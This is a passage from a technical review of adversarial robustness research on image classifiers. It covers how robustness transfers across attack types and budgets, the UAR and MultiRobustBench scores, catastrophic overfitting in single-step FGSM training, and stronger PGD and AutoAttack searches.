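### Two results that do not depend on the units

Even with matched ranges, the sizes in between may not correspond. For example, doubling an elastic budget may add more difficulty than doubling an ℓ∞ budget. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold regardless of how difficulty grows with size.

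Their main example is elastic deformation. Training on elastic budgets of 4 or more generally increased accuracy against elastic attacks of that size, but decreased accuracy against every other type of attack. Rescaling the budgets would change which attacks count as equal in size, but it would not turn a loss of accuracy against a given attack into a gain. The poor transfer therefore comes from the type of distortion rather than the sizes the researchers chose.

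They were not confident that their search for elastic changes, which took 30 steps in training and 100 in testing, came close to the worst case. A better search might lower the elastic scores, but it would not restore the accuracy lost under the other attacks.

The comparison between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training also avoids the problem of units. Kang and colleagues paired ℓ∞ training budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels with ℓ2 budgets of 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800. In each pair, the ℓ2-trained network was slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attack and more accurate under all the other attacks. The paired budgets don't have to be equivalent, because the comparison only requires that some ℓ2 budget offers this trade-off for every ℓ∞ budget worth training on.

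Geometry suggests why. Each image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing all of them by one level produces an ℓ2 length of √150,528, or about 388. An ℓ2 budget of 300 therefore includes every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.77 levels (300 ÷ 388), and also much larger changes concentrated on a few values. The largest ℓ2 ball inside the ℓ∞ set with a budget of 1 has a radius of only 1. In these pairs, ℓ2 training covers a slightly smaller version of the ℓ∞ set and many other changes, so it should lose little under ℓ∞ attack.

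The advantage may be smaller under other budgets. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 2.3/255, which is 29% of the ℓ∞ budget. In Kang and colleagues' pairs, the share is 77%. An ℓ2-trained network could therefore lose more accuracy under ℓ∞ attack with the usual limits than with Kang and colleagues' budgets, even though both comparisons use the same two norms.

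### The Unforeseen Attack Robustness score

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* turned the calibration rule into a score. For an attack A of size ε, its adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that a network of a fixed design reaches after training on A itself. The training size may differ from the test size if that gives a better result. If M is the network being tested, its Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) against A is

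$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack and ε₁ to ε₆ are six calibrated sizes. A score of 100 means that the network does as well overall as specialists, networks trained on the attack in question.

The denominator corrects for how difficult each attack is. At the largest ℓ∞ size, the specialist accuracy on ImageNet-100 is 12.9%, so a network that scores 10% has achieved more than three quarters of what is achievable. At the largest size of an attack that adds artificial fog, the specialist accuracy is 64.7%, so a score of 10% would be a serious failure.

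The researchers took the smallest size to be the largest one at which a trained network still came within three points of ordinary accuracy on unaltered images (87%). The largest was the first that pushed a trained network below 25% or confused people. Within that range, they picked six sizes whose specialist accuracies were as close as possible to those for ℓ∞. For several of the attacks, these were:

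| Attack | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 83.5% | 79.6% | 72.6% | 59.1% | 19.9% |
| ℓ1 | 84.4% | 82.7% | 76.3% | 68.9% | 56.4% | 36.1% |
| Elastic | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |
| JPEG | 85.0% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 72.8% | 34.8% | 1.1% |
| Fog | 85.8% | 83.8% | 79.0% | 68.4% | 67.9% | 64.7% |

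The match is close for the first three sizes and loose for the last two. Fog never becomes very hard for a network trained on it, while the largest JPEG attack defeats even a network trained on it. Dividing by the accuracy of the specialist, the network trained on the attack being tested, corrects some of this mismatch. But the score still depends on how well adversarial training works against each attack. If it works badly against one, a network needs less accuracy to score high on that attack.

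Kang, Sun and colleagues published the calibrated attack sizes and the specialist accuracies in *advex uar*, so other researchers can score a network without training their own specialists or choosing attack sizes that happen to favour their method.

### Stronger ℓ∞ training can reduce wider robustness

The ImageNet version of the test, ImageNet-UA, averages the UAR over six attacks: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor noise, which overlays striped textures. The researchers recommend keeping these attacks out of training. The table shows how the scores changed with the training budget.

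| Trained on | Accuracy on unaltered images | UAR, ℓ∞ | UAR, ℓ2 | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 1,200 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

When the ℓ∞ training budget rose from 4 to 16, the ℓ∞ score rose by 17 points, but the mean score over the other attacks fell by about five points, a decline that a researcher testing only ℓ∞ changes would have missed.

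Lower accuracy on unaltered images could explain part of the fall, but it can't be the main reason. The network trained on the largest ℓ2 budget was less accurate on unaltered images than any of the ℓ∞-trained networks, yet its mean score was 50.5. Heavy ℓ∞ training seems to fit the network specifically to ℓ∞ changes.

The same paper's figures for elastic training agree with the earlier grid. As the elastic training budget rose from 2 to 4 to 8, the elastic score rose from 68 to 81 to 91 and the ℓ∞ score fell from 37 to 36 to 31. All three ℓ∞ scores are well above the 7.3 of an ordinary network, so elastic training does transfer a little to ℓ∞ attacks, but a larger training budget makes the transfer worse.

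### Average and worst-case robustness over 180 attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, applied a similar correction to 16 published CIFAR-10 networks, using nine types of attack at 20 sizes each. To get their competitiveness ratio, they divide a network's accuracy under each attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on the same attack at the same size. Unlike the UAR, they calculate a separate ratio for each attack, then report either the average or the lowest.

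A network trained on all three norms with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A network trained only on ℓ2 changes, with a million extra synthetic images, came close at 65.44. A network that combined perceptual training with variation regularization had the best worst-case ratio, but it was only 3.30. Since a specialist's accuracy can't exceed 100%, that network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case ratio would be at least 10.

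Sizing probably explains some of this collapse. The tests went up to 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 2.5 for ℓ2, about three and five times the usual training budgets. A network can therefore fail the worst-case test on the same kind of change it trained on, if the change is large enough. The specialists it is compared with trained at that larger size. Also, adding an attack can only lower a minimum or leave it unchanged, so a minimum over 180 attacks isn't comparable with a minimum over four.

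Average ratios for individual attack types are less affected by this problem because they cover all 20 sizes. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest. The best results were 38.48 against elastic deformation and 50.35 against StAdv, from two different networks. In a separate experiment with perceptual training, adding synthetic images raised the average over all attacks. But the lowest ratio at any size fell for StAdv and recolouring, and did not improve for elastic deformation.

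Dai and colleagues also compared attacks of nearly equal difficulty, meaning those for which the specialists' error rates differ by no more than three percentage points. Their stability constant is the largest change in a network's accuracy between a known attack and another one, relative to the difference in difficulty, so lower values are better. For each of four training methods, the ℓ2-trained network had a lower constant than its ℓ∞-trained counterpart (1,110 against 2,310 for standard PGD training, for instance). This supports the advantage of ℓ2 training on a second dataset. The exact values mean little, because dividing a modest change in accuracy by a very small difference in difficulty can produce a very large number.

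### Asymmetric transfer

Pairing matters as well as size, because training on attack A may help against attack B even when training on B does not help against A. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, measured this before developing a method that trains on one sampled attack at a time. They started with an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it further on one attack for three epochs (passes through the training data), and recorded how its accuracy changed under every attack. They repeated this for each attack. Besides attacks based on the three norms, they used semantic attacks, which imitate visible effects such as snow, blur or wood grain.

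Training on ℓp changes improved resistance to most semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced resistance to ℓp changes. The entries in the main matrix add up to −0.355, and those in a fuller version with eleven attacks add up to −1.578, where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy under one attack. The table shows the total for each training attack in the fuller version and the average change per test attack.

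| Further training on | Total change over eleven attacks | Average change per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor noise | +0.711 | +6.5 points |
| ℓ1 | +0.579 | +5.3 points |
| ℓ∞ | +0.303 | +2.8 points |
| ℓ2 | +0.198 | +1.8 points |
| Elastic | −0.035 | −0.3 points |
| Blur | −0.056 | −0.5 points |
| Fog | −0.215 | −2.0 points |
| Snow | −0.379 | −3.4 points |
| Pixel | −0.504 | −4.6 points |
| JPEG | −0.991 | −9.0 points |
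| Wood | −1.189 | −10.8 points |

All three norms have positive totals, while seven of the eight semantic attacks have negative totals. The eighth, Gabor noise, is a large exception, so the "semantic" category is too broad to predict transfer.

These numbers are hard to interpret as properties of the attacks because the training was sequential. Each row shows the effect of an attack on a network that earlier rounds had already changed, and a round may do well partly because it repairs damage from the one before. When each round starts where the last one ended, the changes under any given test attack add up to the difference between the first network and the final one. A total of −1.578 over eleven attacks then means that accuracy fell by an average of about 14 points over the whole sequence. This is evidence of forgetting during sequential training, but it needn't mean that each attack on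 its own does more harm than good.

The starting point also favours asymmetry. The network had already trained on ℓ∞ changes, so it had more ℓ∞ robustness to lose than robustness to attacks it had not trained on. Three epochs of further training were sometimes too few even for the attack being trained on, as training on pixel attacks reduced accuracy under pixel attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that training was unstable at this early stage. They adjusted the semantic budgets until the starting network scored between 20% and 60% under most of the attacks. This matches the attacks by how hard they are for an ℓ∞-trained network, but not by how well a network could learn to resist them.

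Other evidence supports the direction of the asymmetry better than its magnitude. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments, for instance, ℓ1 training transferred much better to ℓ∞ changes than the other way round. Separating the asymmetry from the effect of round order would require restarting every round from the same network.

### How far to trust an average drop

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) compares accuracy across norms for ten networks from RobustBench's ℓ∞ ranking. Their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower than their ℓ∞ accuracy, and their accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower.

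These figures are weak evidence. The paper lists five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3, five ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 2, and four ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10, but it does not specify which ones produced the two averages. It also has no table of accuracies for each network and norm. The abstract gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the main text gives 11.2 points for that gap and 23.5 for the drop from ℓ∞ accuracy to accuracy under the worst norm.

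A different attack budget could easily change the result. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained network was 40.4 points less accurate under ℓ1 changes of up to 12 than under ℓ∞ attack, but a small enough ℓ1 budget would have produced no drop. Talluri's finding that ℓ∞-trained networks were weakest against ℓ1 attacks agrees with other studies, but the two averages can't be used to estimate how much robustness usually fails to transfer.

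### Failures that survive careful sizing

The idea behind the UAR applies to earlier results wherever a specialist faced the same attack at the same size. The last column below divides each network's accuracy by the specialist's. The ℓ∞, ℓ1 and rotation rows come from Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks, and the other two come from Laidlaw and colleagues' networks.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Specialist's accuracy | Share retained |
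|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 53.4% | 71.0% | 75% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 16.4% | 66.2% | 25% |
| ℓ∞ | Rotations and shifts | about 9% | about 83% | about 11% |
| Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ | 0.0% | 71.0% | 0% |
| StAdv | Recolouring | 5.1% | 65.0% | 8% |
| Recolouring | StAdv | 0.0% | 53.9% | 0% |

Each comparison uses only one attack size, not the range that Kang and colleagues recommend. But the specialists still classified more than half of their images correctly in every case, so the test attacks were not too large to defend against. By this standard, transfer is poor from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 and between ℓ∞ and spatial changes. Transfer from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ is fairly good, although the raw score of 53.4% might look like a considerable loss.

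The evidence for poor transfer is therefore strongest for spatial attacks, where failures appear both in single comparisons against specialists and in averages over many attack sizes. Very low worst-case scores over long lists of attacks are weaker evidence, because those lists mix new kinds of change with much larger changes of a familiar kind.

Calibration can show that a failure is real, but not why it happens. *Position* (2024) notes that researchers still understand little about which other attacks a given defence will resist. But the calibrated results help to choose between the second and third views in two cases, where training with a larger ℓ∞ or elastic budget lowered resistance to other attacks. If the only problem were that training covered too few changes, resistance should have stayed the same or improved, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one. A conflict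 between features would explain the drop, and so would a network too small to learn the larger set without giving up something else.

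## Why single-step training suddenly loses robustness to stronger searches

Networks trained on FGSM often resist PGD reasonably well for the first part of training. Then, within an epoch or two, their accuracy under PGD falls to about zero while their accuracy under FGSM rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail. The network ends up in the masked state that Tramèr and colleagues had called a degenerate minimum, but the existence of that state doesn't explain why training reaches it so abruptly from weights that already resist both attacks.

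### The collapse in FGSM training

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Some of the one-step training searches started from the unaltered image, and others started from a random point in the allowed set. The team then tested the networks with a 50-step PGD search restarted from ten random points.

| Training search | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
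|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

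A random start prevented the collapse unless the step size was twice the perturbation budget. A step that large always pushes the perturbation to the edge of the allowed set. To stop a run in time, the researchers attacked one batch of training images with five-step PGD after each epoch and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy.

That check works because the collapse also affects the training images. In ordinary overfitting, a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Here, the network has overfitted to the single-step attack, and its accuracy under PGD falls to zero on both training and new images.

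### The same collapse with a different one-step attack

FGSM always takes a step of the same length. DeepFool, another attack, treats the classifier as linear near the image and estimates the smallest perturbation that would change the predicted label. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on a one-step version of DeepFool with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The network they trained with FGSM collapsed much faster, at epoch 13.

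The two networks also failed differently. After the FGSM collapse, changes along the FGSM direction were most harmful at about 20% of their full length. The full step went past the harmful region to a point where the network was correct again, much as it does on the cubic loss curve. In the DeepFool network, longer changes were still more harmful than shorter ones, but the attack had begun to produce shorter ones because the network's gradients had grown. DeepFool divides the change it needs in the network's output by the local slope, so a steeper slope gives a shorter estimated distance to the boundary.

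Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tracked the FGSM collapse batch by batch. Over about 250 batches, accuracy under PGD fell to zero and FGSM changes of every length lost their effect. Short changes became more harmful than long ones only after that. The new decision boundary along the FGSM direction therefore appeared after the loss of robustness and can't have caused it.

Using more search steps in training makes the collapse rarer but does not rule it out. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a problem of adversarial training that is more common with single-step searches. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) also reports it in two-step PGD training at larger perturbation budgets.

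### Variety and length of the training changes

Wong and colleagues thought that the changes FGSM makes vary too little. It moves nearly every input value up or down by the full budget, so the network might learn to resist only those extreme changes. As evidence, they found that PGD's changes against a collapsed network tended to fall between those extremes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether FGSM training collapses because its changes lack variety. They trained a network on PGD changes adjusted so that every value moved by exactly the full budget. This network was 50.64% accurate under PGD, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training. Lack of variety therefore isn't what makes FGSM training collapse, since a search with several steps can train a robust network on these extreme changes alone.

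One proposed explanation is that a random start helps by making the changes to the input shorter on average. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the average change from a random start is about as long as a plain FGSM change of 7/255. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a 7/255 step did equally well, reaching 45.35% accuracy under PGD compared with 45.60% for the random start. The random start only postponed the problem, since training still collapsed at a budget of 10/255.

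Although a shorter step can prevent the collapse, length can't be the whole explanation either, because a longer change doesn't necessarily cause it. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped returning the change to the allowed set after the gradient step. This makes changes about 15% longer than FGSM's on average if the random start is unrelated to the gradient's direction. Yet accuracy under PGD rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

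### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the gradient is the same throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here η is a random change within the ℓ∞ budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points in the same direction everywhere in the set and about 0 if the directions are unrelated.

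On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. In the same epoch, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss from PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss from FGSM, so the single step had been a good search for most of training.

The collapse also occurred in a network with only one convolutional layer and four filters, which are small patterns of weights that the layer applies across the image. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which responds strongly to fine noise. Even weak noise changed which units were active, and the gradient depends on the active units. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

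GradAlign is a penalty added to the training loss to test whether losing alignment matters. It equals 1 minus the cosine above, so it grows as the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point diverge. FGSM training with GradAlign did not collapse at any tested budget, up to 32/255, though it took about three times as long as plain FGSM training.

This intervention is a stronger test than observing that alignment and robustness fall together, but it has not always succeeded. Zhao and colleagues trained three networks with GradAlign at a budget of 16/255, and all three collapsed. Accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 33.1% and ended at 0.0%. The strength of the penalty or the training schedule may explain the difference.

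Where GradAlign works, its penalty keeps the gradient nearly constant, which keeps FGSM accurate almost by definition. The experiments show that the collapse requires the loss surface to curve, but they don't show why training makes it curve.

### Injecting fragile features

One possible reason lies in the data. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse at budgets where it does not normally happen. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image, the same one for all images of a class:

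$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The pattern v(y) consists of broad light and dark patches and moves every value up or down by exactly β. It identifies the class perfectly on unaltered images. How well it survives an attack depends on β and the attack budget ε.

FGSM training on the original images did not collapse at budgets of 4/255 and 6/255. When weak patterns were added to the images, the network ignored them and was about as robust as before. When the patterns were much stronger than the budget, it could classify robustly from the patterns alone. When the pattern strength β was close to the budget ε, training collapsed, and accuracy under PGD fell to zero.

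In the intermediate case, the pattern alone isn't quite enough for robust classification. If β is 8/255 and the budget is 6/255, an attacker can weaken the pattern to 2/255. The image's own light and dark patches can outweigh this weakened pattern, so a robust network must also use the image's original content.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues checked which information their networks used by testing them on images with no pattern and on images with the wrong class's pattern. After ordinary training, a network used only the patterns. A PGD-trained network used both the patterns and the original content. An FGSM-trained network at first used both too, but after the collapse, around epoch 8, it used only the patterns.

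The loss surface began to curve before the collapse, under both PGD and FGSM training. With PGD the curvature soon levelled off, but with FGSM it kept growing and ended about 100 times higher. The researchers suspected that combining the two kinds of features requires this curvature. To test this, they removed from each image whatever overlapped with the patterns. The patterns then no longer interacted with the original content, the curvature stayed low, and training did not collapse in any setting they tried.

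One explanation is that the network first becomes more non-linear so that it can use fragile and robust features together. FGSM depends on the loss being nearly linear, so it eventually stops finding harmful changes to the input. Training then no longer penalizes the network for using fragile features, and the network comes to rely on them because they are easier to learn.

The injection experiments are strong evidence that features in the data can trigger the collapse, but weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, which contain no pattern that identifies the class perfectly. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found a similar rise in curvature when a network collapsed on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. They also trained networks on images with fine detail filtered out and no pattern added. At a budget of 8/255, FGSM training on the filtered images reached 47.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.0%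 on the originals and 49.7% for PGD training on the filtered images. At 16/255, FGSM training on the filtered images still ended at 0.0%. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse at 8/255, but it isn't the only kind of feature involved.

Stronger injected features can also keep PGD from detecting the failure. On ImageNet-100, some collapsed networks withstood PGD but not AutoAttack, so high accuracy under PGD does not prove that one-step training has stayed robust.

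### Features that several classes share

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) study a different property of features, which is whether several classes share them. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from birds, but not from each other. To measure how much a network relies on such cross-class features, they calculated how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score on attacked images. They then compared these contributions between every pair of classes and added up the positive similarities.

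After a collapse in single-step training, this score had fallen to 2.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that forgetting cross-class features is a mechanism behind the collapse. But they measured the score only at epoch 10, at the network's most robust point, and after the collapse, so it is impossible to tell whether the forgetting or the collapse came first. They also did not test whether preserving these features prevents a collapse.

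Their own results for multi-step training suggest that forgetting cross-class features isn't enough to make robustness collapse. With a budget of 8/255, the score fell by nearly two thirds, from 25.6 at the most robust point to 9.0 at the end, while robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. In single-step training, the forgetting is more likely a result of the collapse, after which the attack no longer forces the network to use anything but the easiest features.

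### A backdoor-like trigger

The backdoor account of Zhao and colleagues places the important feature in the attack's changes and not in the image. Besides their penalty on class-wide patterns, which prevented the collapse, they borrowed two ideas from research on backdoors:

- Repairing a collapsed network with one epoch of training on unaltered images. Adversarial training could then regain some robustness, but the collapse tended to recur.
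- Penalizing unusually large weights, which they had found in collapsed networks. At a budget of 16/255, this kept all three training runs stable, with a final accuracy of 36.2% under ten-step PGD, compared with 0.0% without the penalty.

These remedies are useful, but they don't show that the network relies on a trigger, because training on unaltered images or limiting large weights could also help by smoothing the loss surface. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that changes to images within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, although a shared trigger should make them more alike. They suggest that PGD may find more meaningful directions, which would make its changes similar even without a shared trigger.

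Collapsed networks sometimes classify attacked images better than clean ones, which is another argument for a trigger. But in at least one CIFAR-100 network, this could come from having trained on noisy images rather than from a readable pattern. Its accuracy was 39.4% on clean test images, 47.4% under FGSM, and 52.4% on images with only the random change that the training search starts from, which contains no information about the label.

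### The weights drift away

Pan looked for signs of the collapse in the network's weights. During the 100 batches in which the network lost most of its resistance to PGD, its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, so someone tracking only that accuracy would have thought training was going well.

Measurements at shorter intervals showed a brief warning, as the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Most of the fall then took about 75 batches. A three-step PGD search did not reveal it, because accuracy under that search rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell.

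The collapse reached some images earlier than others. About 16% of the images that the network had initially classified robustly lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. Before the collapse, the network had tended to score the correct class only slightly above the others on these images. Images failed in a similar order in a second, independently trained network (rank correlation 0.48). The order therefore depends partly on the images, which fits explanations based on either the data or the weights.

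To explain why training doesn't reverse the loss of robustness, Pan compares the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, in which each new set counts for 0.05%. The average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% between the average and the collapsed weights, so it did almost nothing to push the weights back, and random variation between batches could have carried them away from the robust region.

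The 7.5% change may make the loss look flatter than it is. Pan's training uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the correct class and divides the rest among the other classes. With smoothing of 0.4 in its usual form and ten classes, the loss can't fall below about 1.44, while a network that gives all classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a 7.5% change near the middle of that range would be about 0.14, or a sixth of the range. Averaged weights also tend to have a lower loss than the weights they average, so comparing the two could hide a gain from the collapse.

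In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, accuracy under the training attack doubled during the collapse, which would normally lower the training loss a great deal. Pan's measurements show that the training loss does little to push the weights back to their robust values, but they don't rule out that it helped push them away.

### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights stay robust while the current weights drift, copying the average back into the network should restore its robustness. After each epoch, Pan resets the weights to their average if accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images has fallen more than 8 points below its best value so far. The shortfall never exceeded 6.5 points in runs that didn't collapse, while every collapse began with a drop of at least 9.6 points.

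Pan applied the rule to a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of the four runs with resets collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%. Multi-step training with averaged weights reached 50.49% in the same benchmark.

Most of that 50.45% comes from the underlying method, because three of the four runs never triggered a reset. The best evidence for the reset is the fourth run, which recovered and finished at 50.61%. When Pan repeated that run with a threshold of 10 points, training was identical through epoch 18, but the first reset came one epoch later than in the original. By then the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, without a measured trigger, rescued it to 49.99%.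 The benefit therefore comes from returning to the average, provided this happens early enough. Four runs are too few to show that the rule is reliable, and Pan calculates that they are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

The reset helped plain FGSM training much less, giving 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack. The benchmark's figure for FGSM training without the reset, using the best weights saved during training, is 37.28%. A milder variant of the reset, which continuously pulls the weights towards their average, ended at 0.00%.

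This is a problem for the explanation, because Pan measured the drift and the flat loss in plain FGSM training. Pan answers that the drift there has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the average too, and that the penalties added in the other method remove this bias. But in plain FGSM training, the average stayed robust throughout the collapse.

Both observations can be true if the average lags behind the weights. It reflects roughly the last 2,000 batches, so it can stay robust through a collapse that takes 75 batches. If training continues in the same direction after each reset, the average will follow. Runs from the benchmark fit this explanation, since the average also collapsed in four of eleven CIFAR-10 runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did, and in all nine CIFAR-100 runs with usable records.

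Pan's mathematical argument doesn't prove that averaging cancels the drift. Pan assumes that the displacement is stationary, meaning that it fluctuates around a fixed level, but also that its square grows in proportion to the number of steps. These assumptions conflict, because a stationary displacement doesn't keep growing. An unbiased random walk would produce that growth, but the square of its average over all steps would grow too, at about a third of the rate.

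A nearly flat loss could still explain why a collapsed network doesn't recover by itself, but the failed reset casts more doubt on the idea that random wandering causes the collapse. If the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, something other than random wandering must be pushing the weights.

### Which explanations compete

The easy features described by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues could provide that push. As the network bends its loss surface to combine fragile and robust features, FGSM gets worse at finding adversarial examples, so training penalizes reliance on fragile features less and less. Each small step that way improves accuracy on clean images, as Pan observed. The data would explain the direction of the drift, the bending of the loss surface would explain why FGSM fails to stop it, and the flat training loss would explain why the weights don't return. These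 accounts describe the same event at different levels, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

The two accounts differ on whether the network gains anything by collapsing. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the collapse a shortcut to high accuracy, while Pan describes weights that left a plateau without reaching a lower loss. Comparing the training loss just before and just after a collapse, without label smoothing or averaged weights, would test this more directly than either set of experiments did.

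The trigger account conflicts with the data account more directly, because the two differ on what a collapsed network relies on. If the network infers the label from the attack's changes, as in the trigger account, removing the class-wide part of those changes should reduce its accuracy on attacked images. If it relies on fragile features of the image, as in the data account, its accuracy should hardly change. The injection experiments suggest that the network relies on the image, at least in the modified datasets. After the collapse, it depended almost completely on the class patterns, but the FGSM changes no longer resembled them.

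Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect a small number of abnormally large weights, and in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network a single filter caused most of the harm. Pan found that the damage was much more spread out in a deep network. Restoring the 20% of its weight arrays that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Large weights may still help start the collapse, since penalizing them prevents it, but repairing a few parts of the network afterward isn't enough to restore robustness.

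## Does a stronger search during training fix the transfer?

If gradient masking makes transfer fail, training with a stronger search should help against other searches over the same set of changes. It should help much less against a different set of changes if those failures come from conflicting features or narrow coverage. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly by training with PGD instead of FGSM and then attacking the network with searches not used in training.

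### PGD training and network size

Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in two sizes, one with layers ten times as wide as the other. They trained each size with FGSM and with seven-step PGD, using a budget of 8/255.

| Network and training search | Unaltered images | FGSM | Seven-step PGD | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
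| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Both networks trained with FGSM lost all their accuracy when tested with a different search, so extra width did not help. The wide network lost only 4.2 points after PGD training when the attack increased from seven steps to 20.

Widening the network helped once the search was good enough, raising the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 7.9 points on unaltered images and by 2.1 points under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks could learn the ordinary task, but with PGD training they gave every image the same label. Kurakin and colleagues may therefore have been partly right to suspect that their ImageNet networks were too small, although a larger network would not have fixed their one-step training.

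The main evidence for using PGD as the training search is Mądry and colleagues' finding that repeated restarts reached similar losses. The restarts ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and in nearly perpendicular directions, so a search could miss any one of these endpoints and still find a similar loss at another.

Restarts still made some difference. On MNIST, the PGD-trained network had 93.2% accuracy against a single 40-step search and 90.4% against 20 restarts. A single run therefore missed harmful changes on 2.8% of the images.

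### Stronger searches at the same budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to correct two weaknesses in PGD. One is its fixed step size. AutoAttack's version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

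The other weakness is the usual training loss, cross-entropy. Its gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct class approaches 1, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore stop PGD without changing a single predicted label. Croce and Hein replaced this loss with a ratio of differences between scores:

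$$\text{new loss}=\frac{\max_{k\neq y}s_k-s_y}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

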